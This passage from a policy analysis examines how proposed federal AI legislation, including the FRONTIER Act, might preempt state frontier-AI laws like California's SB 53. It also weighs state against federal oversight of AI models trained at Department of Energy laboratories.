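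Commentators disagree about how much state law the draft would have preempted. Some thought it would preempt only the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does, not just how the legislature worded it. The draft defined development to include training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy. A state could not have avoided preemption by calling a testing requirement a condition of deployment if developers could meet it only by changing how they trained the model. On this reading, the draft would almost certainly have preempted SB 53's framework duty, but it would have left a general law against retaliation in place.

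#### The position in December 2026

As of early December, Congress had not passed a preemption statute. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is narrower than their June draft. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve state purchasing rules and generally applicable laws. Read alone, the word "new" might leave in place the duties that SB 53 already imposes.

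On 19 November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which state laws would survive if they protected people more than the federal law did. Democrats are set to control both chambers in January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). The current bill expires with the old Congress, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

A federal law that sets minimum standards would help states regulate private AI companies but would do little to help them regulate federal laboratories. A clause that leaves stronger state laws in force prevents preemption, but it does not waive federal immunity because it does not clearly authorize states to regulate the federal government. Under such a statute, California could impose stricter testing on OpenAI, but the Department of Energy would remain immune, and Livermore's operator could still argue that the tests controlled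 federal work. If Trahan wants states to be able to hold laboratories to higher standards, the bill will have to name the laboratories.

### State oversight or one federal system?

The best argument for a state role is that the Department would otherwise commission, own and use a model and also judge whether it is safe. Hanford is an uncomfortable precedent, since federal agencies supervised their own contractors there for decades while radioactive waste leaked into the ground. A state has different interests because its residents live near the laboratory and its officials gain nothing from finishing the model on time.

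States have also been readier than Congress to act. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, according to *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Congress has not yet passed a law comparable to the states' laws. Bullock warns that a broad bar on state laws would also block the stronger ones that legislators might pass between 2027 and 2029, as the risks become harder to deny.

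Supporters of a single federal system usually object to a patchwork of 50 sets of rules. Obernolte and Trahan add, in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that AI risks cross state lines. For a project shared between laboratories in California, New York and Illinois, the patchwork is a real but so far small problem. The three states' frameworks are nearly the same, and a laboratory that met New York's shorter reporting deadline would also meet California's. Immunity also already removes many of the duties most likely to conflict.

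Expertise is a better reason for federal rather than state oversight. Bullock argues that the federal government has far more regulatory capacity than any state and is the only body that can realistically be trusted with complex national security projects. New York has put a financial regulator in charge of its AI law. A state official without a clearance could not read the test results for a model trained on El Capitan, let alone judge whether the safeguards were adequate.

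Those with the expertise should set the technical rules for federal laboratories, but expertise does not justify leaving enforcement to the Department. A regulator elsewhere in the federal government could employ cleared inspectors and apply the same standard at all 17 laboratories. States could receive unclassified incident reports, which would place little burden on the Department and help local officials respond to an accident. The June draft was fairly close to this arrangement. It put the regulator in the Department of Commerce, let state attorneys general opt to receive incident reports, and allowed them to seek court orders against violators. But Trahan's summary does not mention federal agencies that train their own models, and courts would probably not read a general duty on developers to include them.
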